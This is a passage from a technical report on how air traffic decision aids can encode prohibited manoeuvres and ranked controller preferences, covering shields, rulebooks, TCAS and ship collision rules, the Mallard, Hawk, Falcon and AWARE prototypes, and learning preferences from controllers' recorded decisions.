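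A formula doesn't find a trajectory, so the aid also needs a planner. Any check covers only the period that the aid predicts. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car overtaking a long truck on a two-lane road. The car obeys every rule within its planning horizon, but there is a no-overtaking sign beyond it. By the time the planner takes the sign into account, the car may have no room to finish overtaking or to drop back. An aid could make the same mistake if it held BAW123 at 320 until AEU666 was clear and too little of the sector then remained for the climb to 360.

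Many planners calculate the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the formula, rather than only whether it does. For example, a miss distance of 7.5 NM satisfies a 5 NM rule by 2.5 NM. If the programmer just adds this margin to the objective function, the prohibition becomes a penalty again.

### A filter on a learned policy

A learned policy is a function, produced by training, that picks an action for each traffic situation. It contains no list of rules to which a programmer could add a prohibition, so designers put a filter, often called a shield, on its output. The filter lets permitted actions through and replaces the others. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) keeps the filter separate from the learning method, so designers can choose any method. But the filter works only inside a certified set of states. Outside that set, the procedure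 ends or resets the run, which is possible in a simulator but not with aircraft in flight.

Shields also differ in how much risk they allow. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds shields from a model of the environment and a safety property by calculating the risk of every action in every state. It used risk limits of 1% and 0.1% in a small test world where the agent could slip into lava, and a limit of zero in another where the agent had to avoid an adversary. An agent without a shield learned the lava task reasonably well but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. A limit of 1% is not a prohibition in this report's sense, but a limit of zero may leave no permitted action where outcomes are uncertain.

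Even a filter that works as designed may not help. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) took a policy for keeping small drones at least 100 metres apart by changing their speed, and corrupted its position and speed data. Their filter computed the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the data, then tested whether slowing down, holding speed or speeding up would satisfy a safety condition one second later. It chose the permitted action closest to the policy's own. In 100 simulated runs per setting, with about 65 drones per run, the filter made no measurable difference to how often drones came within 100 metres of each other.

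The researchers then gave the dangerous picture to the policy and let it choose its own actions. Violations fell from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02, although with perfect data they rose from 0.02 to 0.08. Zongo and Wei think that the policy had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps, and that a filter that checked only one step ahead interrupted those solutions. They still consider filtering actions useful because only that method offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy, which a certifier may require.

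The worked encounter shows another weakness of choosing the closest permitted action. Suppose a policy proposes a left turn of 25° and the filter looks for the nearest heading that does not cross ahead. Left turns of 20°, 15° and 10° all cross ahead, but a left turn of 5° does not. A filter that enforced only the prohibition on crossing ahead would choose that turn, and A would pass half a mile behind B. If the filter also enforced the minimum, it would choose a right turn of 5°, with 0.2 NM to spare. A controller would probably turn A further. It seems better to have the policy choose again from the permitted options than to shift its proposal to the nearest permitted option.

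With more aircraft, the constraints for different pairs can conflict. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (2025) addresses this partly by penalising policies during training for entering situations where constraints could conflict. Policies trained with the filter did better on every measure than those trained without it.

The filter should also not depend on the same data as the policy. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a filter can fail along with the planner if both use the same corrupted camera stream or map. In air traffic control, a wrong wind forecast could make both fail. Learned safety layers also have limits. After tests exposed them in *Aero-VPA*, a 2026 control system for agile flight, the system gained a filter with no learned parts.

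### Ensured separation as a constraint

All of these methods test what the software expects to happen, whereas ensured separation is about what happens if the expectation is wrong. The programmer therefore needs a set of possible futures, with late turns, slow climbs, changed winds and radio failures (the case that Kent and colleagues' agent, Mallard, simulates). The constraint is then:

In every future in the set, each pair of aircraft stays at least 5 NM or 1,000 feet apart at every moment up to the horizon, even if the controller gives no further instruction.

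The 5° right turn fails this test. If A's pilot starts it 30 seconds late, the miss distance drops from 5.2 to 4.9 NM. The 10° right turn still gives 7.0 NM after the same delay, and 6.5 NM after a minute.

A plan with several clearances needs a test after each one, because the radio may fail before the next. For example, a plan that climbs BAW123 before turning AEU666 fails the test after the first clearance. However, some conflicts take two clearances to resolve, so the programmer can't require full separation after every clearance. A workable rule is that no clearance may create a conflict that only a later one removes, and no conflict may remain after the last.

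Ensured separation is stricter than what many shields require. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a type of shield that allows an action as long as a feasible backup trajectory remains. For ensured separation, the backup has to work without a further instruction, so "turn AEU666 if the climb is slow" doesn't count.

Nobody can test every future, so the team has to limit the range of delays, winds and climb rates it considers. Zongo and Wei found that the choice of limits matters a good deal. When they assumed only a tenth of the largest possible data error, correcting the policy's data lost most of its benefit under moderate or severe corruption. Assuming the full error caused extra violations when the data was good. Seven-tenths worked well across the range of data quality. Similarly, an aid that allowed for every imaginable wind might find no clearance to propose.

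### When every option is barred

Suppose traffic to the south of A blocks every right turn, and aircraft above and below block a change of level. Left turns either cross ahead of B or pass too close, so the aid has no manoeuvre to propose. The team should agree with controllers beforehand on what the aid does in this case, or a programmer will end up deciding alone.

The aid could relax its rules in a fixed order. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed a method for this at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and described it in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rulebook is a set of rules with a ranking. Each rule gives every outcome a violation score, which is zero if the outcome complies. An outcome x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. No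 outcome counts as infeasible, because a car that cannot avoid a crash still has to do something. The scores should therefore reflect how bad a breach is. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't stop will at least slow down.

For the worked encounter, the rulebook could rank separation first, crossing ahead second and the size of the turn last. A right turn of 40° scores (0, 0, 40) and a left turn of 25° scores (0, 1, 25). The right turn ranks higher because it avoids crossing ahead, however small the left turn is. If traffic also blocks the right turn, the remaining options are the left turn and doing nothing, which scores (2.2, 0, 0) because it leaves separation 2.2 NM below the minimum. The left turn then ranks higher, so the aid proposes the forbidden manoeuvre.

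The controllers should decide whether that is acceptable. If they would turn A ahead of B to prevent a loss of separation, the rule's record should include that exception. If they would not, the ranking must not override the rule. Either way, the aid should flag for the controller any advisory that breaks a rule.

Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule at the bottom of the ranking preserves every strict preference the rulebook already had. But a new prohibition usually has to go near the top, where it may reverse earlier choices, so designers have to repeat their tests. They can also leave two rules unranked against each other, as *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) explains. A self-driving car then needs some way to break the tie, but an aid can show both options and let the controller choose.

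*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) adds ranked rules to an optimiser using slacks, variables that let a plan break a constraint by a measured amount. Its catalogue of 25 rules ranks collisions with pedestrians and cyclists above collisions with vehicles, and both well above intruding on a lane. Programmers who build such tiers from weights alone should check the values, because enough small gains could again outweigh a serious breach. The right ranking may also depend on the situation. In *ScenicRules* (2026), for example, an ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules of the road.

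Another solution is a fallback, a simple procedure that takes over when the normal search finds nothing. Erzberger and Heere's algorithm looks for turns that keep the aircraft separated. If none exists within the limit on bank angle, it picks the turn with the largest minimum separation. In their concept, the system may send its manoeuvre straight to the aircraft without the controller's approval when time is short. *Towards Safe World Models* stresses that an alarm alone is not enough, and that a fallback needs a trusted backup and a condition for switching to it.

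When it finds no permitted option, an aid that only gives advice would normally return the decision to the controller, who may have options that the software lacks, such as asking the next sector to accept an unusual level. An empty display could also mean that there is no conflict, so the aid should state that it found no permitted option and show what blocked each one. It should do this early, because the controller in the worked encounter has less than four and a half minutes, and a fruitless search shouldn't take up one of them.

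### Prohibitions in cockpits and on ships

The collision avoidance system TCAS works on board an aircraft, independently of controllers. When another aircraft comes dangerously close, TCAS gives the pilots a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". Pilots must normally follow this advisory, whereas controllers are free to reject an advisory from a decision aid.

At low altitude, TCAS removes options from its list to keep aircraft from hitting the ground. According to *Low level events* (2016), a safety bulletin, TCAS does not tell pilots to increase their descent when they are below 1,550 feet above the ground, or to descend when they are below 1,100 feet. Below 1,000 feet it gives no resolution advisories, although it still warns of nearby traffic, as a guide on SKYbrary, an aviation safety website, explains. Each limit has a tolerance of 100 feet either way, so that it does not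 switch on and off rapidly over hilly terrain. An aid for controllers would need a similar tolerance, because a predicted miss distance close to the 5 NM limit could cross it at every radar update.

These limits depend on the aircraft's radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground. SKYbrary's *TCAS II RA at Very Low Altitude* describes a resolution advisory issued at only about 100 feet, apparently because of faulty altimeter data. A hard constraint does not protect the aircraft if the software checks it against a wrong measurement.

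The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, "unless doing so would jeopardise the safety of the aircraft". It also prohibits them from manoeuvring in the opposite sense, with no exception. A pilot advised to climb may therefore decline if climbing would endanger the aircraft, but may not descend instead. According to the UK CAA's *FODCOM 1902 ACAS*, this is because the two aircraft's systems may have exchanged data before selecting a direction. A pilot who does the opposite may end up moving the same way as the other aircraft.

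Seeing the other aircraft does not lift the ban. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, wants flight manuals to give no weight to sightings that contradict a resolution advisory, and ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, notes that the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the advisory. Although the ban has no exceptions of its own, it applies alongside other rules. ICAO gives stall, windshear and ground proximity warnings precedence over TCAS, and the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General* leaves the pilot responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision.

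Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". SKYbrary's *ACAS* refers to the 2002 collision between a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 at Überlingen, Germany, in its guidance for controllers. An aid would have to withhold all advisories for an aircraft that is following TCAS. Its designers would also have to decide how the aid receives the pilot's report, which pilots make only when their workload allows.

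The prohibitions in the collision regulations for ships, reproduced in NOAA's *Navigation Rules* (2026), are less absolute. When two power-driven ships in sight of each other are crossing and risk a collision, Rule 15 requires the ship that has the other on its right to keep clear and, "if the circumstances of the case admit", to avoid crossing ahead. If the aircraft in the worked encounter were ships, Rule 15 would apply to A. B would have to hold its course and speed, but could act if A was clearly failing to keep clear. If B did act, Rule 17(c) would forbid it, again if circumstances admit, from turning left when the other ship is on its left.

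If A turns right by 10°, late but correctly, it passes 7.5 NM from B. If B turns left by 10° at the same moment, the turns cancel out and the miss distance returns to 2.8 NM. If B turns right by 10° instead, the miss distance grows to 12.1 NM.

A programmer can't write Rule 17(c) as a hard constraint without deciding what "the circumstances of the case" are. Shallow water or a third ship on B's right might count, but the rule doesn't list them, and Rule 2(b) allows departures from any of the rules when special circumstances make them necessary to avoid immediate danger. When a ship detects another by radar alone, Rule 19(d) applies instead, and it bans certain left turns only "so far as possible". The programmer could list the circumstances that allow a left turn, or bar the turn outright and return the decision to the ship's officer when no other option remains. An outright ban is easier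 to test, but it leaves the officer without advice in some of the most dangerous situations.

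## Writing preferred techniques as ordered rules

An aid that has ruled out the forbidden manoeuvres must still choose among the permitted ones. Controllers tend to try these in a familiar order, which a programmer can write down as a list for each class of conflict, such as two level aircraft meeting head-on. The aid then classifies each conflict and tests the manoeuvres on the matching list in turn until one leaves the traffic free of conflicts.

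The programmer has to leave prohibited manoeuvres off the list altogether, because the aid can still select a manoeuvre that is listed last. An ordered list is also a more rigid way to express preferences than penalties are. If a turn behind is listed before a turn ahead, the aid will select the turn behind even when it adds 60 miles, unless the programmer sets a limit beyond which a detour counts as a failure.

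### Rules from kiln operators

Cement plants were using operators' rules in software by the late 1970s. According to a patent, *Method of controlling a rotary kiln during start-up*, engineers had first tried to control kilns with mathematical models, but the results were disappointing and led to no commercial product. From the mid-1970s, the Danish company FLS instead wrote kiln operators' experience as rules in ordinary words. One rule might call for slightly more fuel when the kiln is slightly too cool.

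The software applied these rules with fuzzy logic, in which a temperature can be partly "OK" and partly "low". Each rule counts to the extent that its condition holds, and the software blends the results into one setting. *Intelligent control system of an industrial lime kiln process* places the first experiments at a cement plant in 1978 and the first such system for a lime kiln at a Swedish pulp mill a year later. At Oregon Portland Cement, Skjøth (1984) found that the rules made operating decisions more consistent and less dependent on each operator's approach. Many cement companies that tried newer, model-based systems have returned to fuzzy logic because it is more robust, according to *high level control in cement production*, an article in the trade magazine World Cement.

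An aid for air traffic controllers has to pick one manoeuvre, so it makes more sense to rank the options than to blend them. Blending suits a kiln because a fuel setting halfway between two sensible ones is usually sensible too, but averaging a left turn and a right turn would send the aircraft straight on into the conflict.

### Early rule-based systems for air traffic

In *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Air Traffic Control Automation* (1989), Spencer describes a program from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory that handled the two easiest training problems of the Boston en route centre. When two aircraft were due to cross too closely, the program tried sending each one above or below the other. It gave each plan penalty points for conflicts and other faults, such as an arrival too high to land, and kept the plan with the fewest points.

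In one test, TW41 was about to descend towards Boston and was in conflict with M707. Sending TW41 below M707 would have caused a new conflict with a third aircraft, AC49, so the program rejected that plan. An earlier descent would have taken TW41 below both aircraft, but the program searched only one change ahead and did not find this option.

Spencer also had trouble with the rules themselves. Each rule ran whenever the facts in the computer's memory matched its conditions, but in air traffic the facts keep changing. Programmers had to write extra code to delete outdated conclusions and to keep each trial plan's facts separate. With many similar aircraft, the number of possible matches between rules and facts could also grow very quickly. Programming tricks helped, but they made the code harder to follow, and a small change to one rule could then greatly affect performance. Spencer therefore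 doubted that the approach suited a program that has to keep up with live traffic.

Fixed sequences of manoeuvres are easier to manage. Erzberger's *Automated Conflict Resolution for Air Traffic Control* (2006) lists 12 types of conflict, each with a preferred aircraft to move and a sequence of manoeuvres modelled on the clearances controllers customarily give. For two cruising aircraft on crossing tracks, the algorithm tries up to five other levels for one aircraft and then up to five for the other. It then tries up to 32 turns for each aircraft, and finally six speed changes for each. That makes at most 86 trials, but this type of conflict usually needs fewer than five.

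The algorithm accepts the first manoeuvre that works and uses those that fail to rule out others. If another aircraft blocks a climb, for example, it skips all the higher levels. If nothing works, it tries again when the loss of separation is two minutes closer, by which time the traffic may have changed.

Erzberger took only part of this order from controllers, who differ a good deal in whether they prefer turns or level changes. He put level changes first because they caused less delay in simulations. He also had to add rules for traffic denser than any controllers had handled.

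In a simulation of one day's traffic over Cleveland, with 7,000 flights, the algorithm resolved 99% of the conflicts between aircraft arriving at the same point and all other conflicts. With 26,000 flights, it resolved 94% of the arrival conflicts and all the others. Erzberger attributes the failures to a five-minute limit on the delay a solution could cause. The algorithm does not need a controller's approval, so these figures do not measure whether controllers would have accepted its solutions.

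The decision-tree tool in *A knowledge‐based conflict resolution tool for en‐route air traffic controllers* (2008) has even less evidence to support it. Its developers lacked the conflict detection software it needed, so they could not test it in simulation.

### How Agent Mallard builds a plan

Mallard, the agent that Kent and colleagues described in January 2026, combines a ranked list with a simulation of the whole sector. They designed it for airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS routes. Each route has a lane 3.5 NM to either side of its centreline, so the two lanes are 7 NM apart. The navigation standard requires each aircraft to stay within 1 NM of its lane, so aircraft in different lanes of a route are at least 5 NM apart. Mallard can therefore choose from a few lanes instead of 72 headings.

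Mallard first gives every aircraft the most efficient plan, as if there were no other traffic. It then runs these plans up to an hour ahead in a digital twin, a simulation of the airspace built and checked against operational data. The simulation includes every aircraft in the sector or due to enter it within 15 minutes, with varied wind, delayed pilot responses and a loss of radio contact. Mallard repeats this cycle every few seconds.

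If the simulation shows any conflicts, Mallard takes the earliest one and classifies it by three features:

| Feature | Classes |
|---|---|
| Vertical movement | Both level; one level and one climbing; one level and one descending; one climbing and one descending |
| Headings | Head-on; crossing; parallel |
| Speeds | Similar; first aircraft faster; second aircraft faster |

This gives 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. The vertical classes do not seem to cover two climbing aircraft, which Erzberger treats as a separate type.

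Mallard then looks up the strategies for that class. Its general library puts them in this order:

1. For a head-on conflict at one level, move both aircraft into parallel lanes.
2. Have one aircraft descend.
3. Have one aircraft climb, if the lower level is unavailable.
4. Separate the aircraft laterally while they exchange levels, then return them to their routes.
5. Match their speeds and have one follow the other.
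6. Try additional strategies or variants.

The order of techniques depends on the class of conflict. When one aircraft is catching up with another, for example, speed control or a temporary lane change comes first. Kent and colleagues are not entirely consistent about head-on conflicts, because their text also mentions vertical separation as a priority.

### A head-on conflict, step by step

Suppose aircraft C flies east and aircraft D flies west along the same route. They are 120 NM apart, both at level 350 and flying at 480 knots, so they will meet in seven and a half minutes. Mallard classifies the conflict as level, head-on and similar in speed.

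Mallard then looks for the instructions that cause the conflict. Each aircraft's plan has instructions to hold level 350, follow the centreline and descend later. The descents don't contribute to the conflict, so Mallard keeps them. It replaces only the instruction to follow the centreline, and its first choice is a lane change for both aircraft.

Kent and colleagues' table of strategies describes this as offsetting the aircraft "on the same side of centreline". The rest of the paper makes clear that each aircraft moves to its own left, or each to its own right. If both move left, C takes the northern lane and D the southern one. A controller would understand the phrase at once, but a programmer has to define "side" by the direction of flight, because the literal reading would put C and D in one lane, still flying towards each other. Both aircraft also have to move, because each lane is only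 3.5 NM from the centreline.

C and D must later return to the centreline. Mallard ties instructions to conditions instead of times, so C and D return only once they have passed each other and are far enough apart. A plan that sent them back after eight minutes would rely on the prediction that they will be 8 NM past each other by then. If D met a headwind and flew 60 knots slower than predicted, they would be side by side at eight minutes, and turning back would bring them together. Each instruction also has a completion condition, so the software can detect if a pilot has not carried it out.

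Mallard now simulates the whole sector again, because the new lanes may cause other conflicts. Suppose aircraft E is ahead of C on another route 8 NM to the north, also flying east at level 350 but more slowly. C would have overtaken E at a distance of 8 NM from the centreline, but from the northern lane it will pass only 4.5 NM away, so the lane change has created a new conflict.

Mallard cannot resolve C's conflict with E by moving C back to the right, because it bans such reversals until C and D have passed each other. Without the ban, the search could alternate endlessly between sending C left to avoid D and right to avoid E. The ban applies separately to lateral and vertical changes, so C could still change level. If Mallard instead moves E into E's left lane, no conflicts remain in any of the simulated futures, and Mallard accepts the plan.

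If that change had failed, Mallard would have undone it and tried the next strategy for C and E. If every strategy for C and E had failed, it would have gone back to C and D and tried a descent. This method is called backtracking. Mallard makes at most three changes in succession before it goes back. With five strategies for each conflict, it would therefore simulate at most 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 plans.

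The published algorithm counts every conflict it resolves towards the limit, so four unrelated conflicts in the initial plans would normally exceed it, even if each had an easy solution. Kent and colleagues chose the limit during testing and note that it could be higher.

When the search finds nothing, Mallard finds unoccupied levels for both aircraft in the conflict, sends them there at once and alerts the human controllers. This fallback gives up the agreed exit levels and any fuel savings, and Kent and colleagues count it as a failure in their tests.

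The plan that Mallard accepted for C, D and E is safe but more complicated than necessary. It moves three aircraft into other lanes and then has to bring them back. A descent by D to level 340, normally a westbound level, might have solved the original conflict without disturbing C or E. Mallard never tests this because it explores everything that could follow a lane change before trying the next strategy. Kent and colleagues expect the search to find simple plans early in most cases, but do not guarantee it. A search that tested each change on its own before testing any pair of changes would have found the descent.

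The evidence for Mallard is still preliminary. Active controllers and instructors in the UK reviewed its classes, strategies and some example conflicts. They found that its logic broadly matched their own, but suggested changes to the order of the strategies. In early tests on a few training scenarios with isolated conflicts, Mallard found solutions that caused no further conflicts in the simulation. But Kent and colleagues report no success rate and do not say how many controllers took part. Tests with realistic traffic and a comparison with human controllers were still to come.

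### Hawk and Falcon

Instructors graded two prototype agents, Hawk and Falcon, for Carvell and colleagues. Hawk uses a decision tree with two sets of rules. The main rules keep aircraft separated and resolve conflicts. Hawk then uses the others to try to shorten each aircraft's path and reduce the time it spends below its cruising level. In one exercise, Hawk gave two aircraft complementary headings so that they were far enough apart to exchange levels safely.

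Its developers took the rules from interviews with experts, training material and instructors' comments on practice exercises. The comments can add rules that the other sources lack, because a controller may never think to mention that a certain turn is a bad idea but will probably object when they see the software make it.

Falcon searches for plans instead of choosing from a list of techniques. It represents each aircraft's path as a series of points, each with a level, and improves these plans with an optimiser called CMA-ES. The optimiser generates a batch of varied plans, scores them for safety, exit conditions and efficiency, and generates the next batch around the best ones. Falcon can therefore find a solution that nobody wrote into a rule, but it favours turning one aircraft behind another, or using a tidy heading, only if this improves the score.

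Kent and colleagues say that paths from optimisers often look erratic to controllers and can be hard to put into standard radio phrases. The paths may also be harder for developers to correct. If an instructor dislikes one of Hawk's turns, its developers can look for the rule that produced it, whereas Falcon's developers have to change the scoring and see what the optimiser does next. However, Hawk did not get a better safety grade than Falcon, despite its readable rules.

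### Testing every option before ranking

An aid can also test all its options and then rank the ones that work. *Insights into Conflict Detection and Resolution Integration in AI-Enhanced Air Traffic Control* (Pérez-Castán, Albalá Pedrera and colleagues, 2026) describes such a tool from AWARE, a European research project. The tool is part of an AI assistant for controllers, but it uses fixed rules rather than AI.

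For each conflict, the tool considers five kinds of manoeuvre for either aircraft: an early climb to an approved level, a direct route to a later waypoint, a delayed climb or descent, a change of 1,000 or 2,000 feet, and levelling off. It tests each manoeuvre with delays of 0, 15 and 30 seconds, because the controller needs time to read the advisory and speak to the pilot. A solution counts as conflict-free only if it works in all three cases. It expires after 30 seconds, and the tool calculates again.

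The tool ranks the remaining solutions first by safety. Solutions rank higher if they cause no conflict even beyond the next ten minutes and need no later clearance to undo them. The tool then ranks by efficiency, with an early climb first and a direct route second, and then by the size of any level change. If solutions still tie, it chooses the one that moves the aircraft that is farther from the closest point of approach, and finally the one that skips the fewest waypoints.

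Pérez-Castán and colleagues tried the tool on flights over Switzerland, after changing their entry times to create conflicts. In one case, an aircraft cruising at level 370 was two minutes from passing 1.5 NM from another, which was descending from 390 to 370. A third aircraft at 380 limited the options:

| Aircraft | Manoeuvre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising | Direct to the second or third waypoint | No conflict |
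| Cruising | Climb 1,000 or 2,000 feet | Conflict with the third aircraft |
| Descending | Direct to the second or third waypoint | Conflict with the third aircraft |
| Descending | Descend 1,000 feet | Conflict with the third aircraft |
| Descending | Descend 2,000 feet | Conflict with the cruising aircraft |
| Descending | Level off at 380 | Conflict with the third aircraft |

The tool chose the direct route to the second waypoint because that route skipped fewer waypoints. A controller can see in the table why the cruising aircraft could not climb instead. The tool tested and ranked these options in one or two seconds on an ordinary computer.

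But both valid routes led to points in the next sector, so the controller would have had to coordinate with a colleague there in less than two minutes. The tool records whether each solution needs coordination, but ignores this when ranking them. This didn't affect the ranking here because both solutions needed coordination. In another case, the tool might rank a solution that needs coordination above one that the controller could use at once.

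In November 2025, nine controllers from several air navigation service providers saw the prototype at a control centre in Malmö and then discussed it in interviews. They usually turned first to direct routes, headings and speed, and considered level changes more intrusive. The prototype offers no headings or speed changes, so it could not propose many of their first choices. They also objected to advisories that are technically safe but go against local practice. If the tool proposed a crossing at 7 NM where they would normally leave more room, they would feel obliged to watch the two aircraft closely, which would add to their workload.

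Most of the controllers wanted to see several solutions when they had time to compare them. Under high workload, some would accept a single solution if they trusted the tool. These are opinions about an early prototype, and the interviews did not measure whether it helped anyone control traffic.

### Weighing ranked rules

Although all these designers consulted controllers or drew on their customary clearances, they arrived at different orders:

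| Source of the order | Early choices | Later choices |
|---|---|---|
| Erzberger, two cruising aircraft on crossing tracks | A new level for either aircraft | Turns, then speed changes |
| Kent and colleagues, head-on at one level | Parallel lanes | Descent, climb, exchange of levels, matched speeds |
| Pérez-Castán and colleagues, the prototype | Early climb, then a direct route | Other changes of level |
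| Pérez-Castán and colleagues, the controllers' own order | Direct routes, headings and speed | Changes of level, with levelling off last |

Some of the differences come from the airspace, since Mallard's parallel lanes do not exist everywhere. Others come from the designers' aims, such as Erzberger's to reduce delay. Another reason to put levels early is that they ensure separation. A ranked list can therefore look like standard practice when it is one designer's compromise between several aims.

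Controllers can at least inspect the compromise. A controller who dislikes an advisory can see which class and strategy produced it and suggest a different order for that class. But the log of a system like Mallard shows only that a lane change came first on the list, so the rule record has to include the developers' reason for putting it there.

Rules can also affect each other in ways that are hard to see when reading them one at a time. Mallard's ban on reversals and its rule of resolving the earliest conflict first are each sensible, but together they can rule out the best solution to a later conflict. If Mallard has moved C to the right to avoid some other aircraft, it cannot use C's left lane to avoid D until the earlier danger has passed. Developers who add or reorder a rule therefore have to repeat their tests, as they would with a rulebook.

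Simulation catches later conflicts only within the period the software looks ahead. For most conflicts, Erzberger required a manoeuvre to stay free of conflict for 12 minutes, so the software would have accepted one that caused a conflict in the thirteenth. A longer period would have made solutions harder to find and relied on less accurate predictions. Mallard looks much further ahead, but errors in its data or its model of flight would carry over into its plans. Kent and colleagues also warn that it may be unable to handle dense groups of aircraft, because its strategies deal with one pair at a time.

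An aid that has time left after finding an acceptable plan could search for a better one. Erzberger considered this for his algorithm, and the AWARE tool already compares all its valid solutions, although it has far fewer to test than Mallard. The aid would then need a way to compare safe plans. The developers could write more ranked criteria, as Pérez-Castán and colleagues did, or give each plan a numerical score, which would bring back the problem of choosing weights.

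## Learning preferences from recorded decisions

Developers can fit an aid's weights to records of what controllers did instead of choosing the weights themselves. This may also reveal preferences that no controller mentioned in an interview.

Good records of controllers' decisions are hard to find. Surveillance data show where aircraft flew, but *A Machine Learning Framework for Predicting ATC Conflict Resolution Strategies* (Guleria, Tran and colleagues, 2021) points out that such data contain no conflicts to learn from, because controllers resolved them in advance. It is also difficult to tell from the data how any one controller works. Researchers can avoid both problems by having controllers resolve simulated conflicts.

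### Four methods

| Method | Input | Output | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Traffic situations, each with the controller's decision | A policy that picks a decision for a new situation | New situations resemble the recorded ones |
| Inverse reinforcement learning or inverse planning | Flight paths and a model of how aircraft move | A cost for any path | The controller comes close to minimising some cost that the model can express |
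| Pairwise preference learning | Choices between two solutions to the same conflict | A score for any solution | The higher a solution scores, the more often the controller chooses it |
| Constraint inference | Flight paths and, usually, a known cost | The states or actions that the controller rules out | The controller would have taken a cheaper option if it had been allowed |

Suppose the records show a controller turning aircraft A right by 10° in the worked encounter. A cloned policy would propose about the same turn whenever the traffic looked similar. An inverse method would search for a cost function that makes 10° the best turn, and a planner could then apply that function to an aircraft on a different course. Pairwise learning requires a record of which other turn the controller rejected.

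A 5° turn was shorter and still met the minimum, but the controller passed it over. Constraint inference might therefore produce a rule that this controller doesn't accept miss distances below some value between 5.2 and 7.5 NM. That rule could be right, but the controller may just prefer round numbers.

### Copying decisions

Guleria and colleagues had two controllers resolve the same simulated conflicts in a sector near Singapore, using only turns. They kept 612 resolutions from controller A and 571 from controller B. The two worked differently. Controller A moved the aircraft farther from the crossing point in 432 cases, and consistently sent it behind the other. Controller B moved the nearer aircraft 323 times and the farther one 248 times. On average, A began the manoeuvre 6.6 minutes before the loss of separation and took the aircraft 11 NM off its track, while B began 8.7 minutes before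 and took it 16 NM off. Their average separations were still similar, at 8.5 NM for A and 8.8 NM for B.

The researchers trained a separate set of five random forests for each controller. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees. The first forest predicted which aircraft the controller would move. The others predicted when the turn would start, the heading, the greatest distance off track and the waypoint where the aircraft would rejoin its route. Each forest also received the predictions of those before it, so an early mistake carried through to the rest of the plan.

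The first forest chose the right aircraft in 95.1% of A's conflicts and 93.7% of B's. Always choosing the farther aircraft would have been right in 71% of A's conflicts, and always choosing the nearer one would have been right in 57% of B's, so the models had learned much more than each controller's usual choice. The average heading errors were 5.2° for A and 3.7° for B. In one conflict, A turned flight SQ160 left 6.26 minutes before the loss of separation and took it 14.8 NM off track. The models predicted a left turn at 6.19 minutes and 12.3 NM off track.

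These results are weaker evidence of how an aid would perform. All the conflicts took place at five crossing points, with small random changes to the aircraft's start times. Guleria and colleagues repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, so the test conflicts always resembled those in training. They acknowledge this limitation.

The inputs may also have made the task too easy. They include details of the manoeuvre itself, such as the initial heading of the aircraft that the controller moved and the direction of its turning point. A working aid would not have these details before the controller decided. The paper's diagram shows all five forests receiving the same basic inputs.

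Most of the wrong choices of aircraft occurred when the two were about equally far from the crossing point. The researchers attribute these errors to random choices by the controllers. The controllers may instead have used a cue missing from the inputs, in which case more data of the same kind would not help.

In a later thesis, *Enhancing Air Traffic Conflict Resolution Through Machine Learning*, Guleria (2024) extended the work to eight controllers. With up to 7.5% random noise added to the data, the models still chose the right aircraft more than 92.7% of the time. Average errors stayed below 5.3° in heading and 5.3 NM in the manoeuvre's starting point. At 480 knots, 5.3 NM is about 40 seconds of flight, which could matter a good deal in a late conflict.

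The thesis also tested whether controllers would choose such solutions, and they picked one that matched their own strategy in over 70% of the scenarios. This supports the idea that familiar advisories are easier to accept.

### When a copied policy drifts

A cloned policy that makes one plan per conflict has little opportunity to compound its errors. If it acts repeatedly, each action changes the traffic in which it must choose the next one. If it departs from what the controller would have done in 1% of its decisions, the chance of at least one departure over 40 decisions is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. After a departure, the traffic may be unlike any in the records, which makes another departure more likely.

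If a controller always turns aircraft A by 10°, the recorded decisions include no example of what to do when A has turned by only 5° and its pilot was slow to start. A policy learned from those decisions could reach that situation by making the smaller turn. In the nearest recorded situations, the conflict might already have been solved, so the policy might send A back to its route.

A policy learned from recorded decisions can do well in tests on recorded data and still fail in flight. *Aero-VPA* compared a cloned flight policy with an expert on 5,000 recorded moments held out of training. The policy's typical error was 0.02 metres per second, and it agreed with the expert on the type of manoeuvre 98% of the time. The policy and two variants then flew 60 missions, and all three failed every mission by crashing or running out of time.

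To find out why, the researchers replaced one input at a time with the same input from another moment. Replacing the camera image or the goal hardly changed the policy's command, but replacing its own previous command changed it a lot. The policy had learned to repeat its last command, which almost always worked on expert data because one command was nearly the same as the next. When they removed the previous command from the inputs, the new policy copied the measured velocity instead.

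A model of a controller could learn a similar shortcut. At most radar updates the controller gives an aircraft no new clearance, so a model that always predicted "no change" would be right nearly every time. Accuracy per update would therefore be a poor measure of whether the model can predict when a controller would act. Developers could easily adapt the swap test by moving the conflicting aircraft to the other side. If the proposed turn stays the same, the model has not learned to avoid that aircraft.

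An aid that only gives advice should drift more slowly, because the controller keeps correcting the traffic. But controllers who accept many advisories will gradually be managing traffic that the aid helped create. If developers retrain the model on those accepted advisories, they will be training it partly on its own output.

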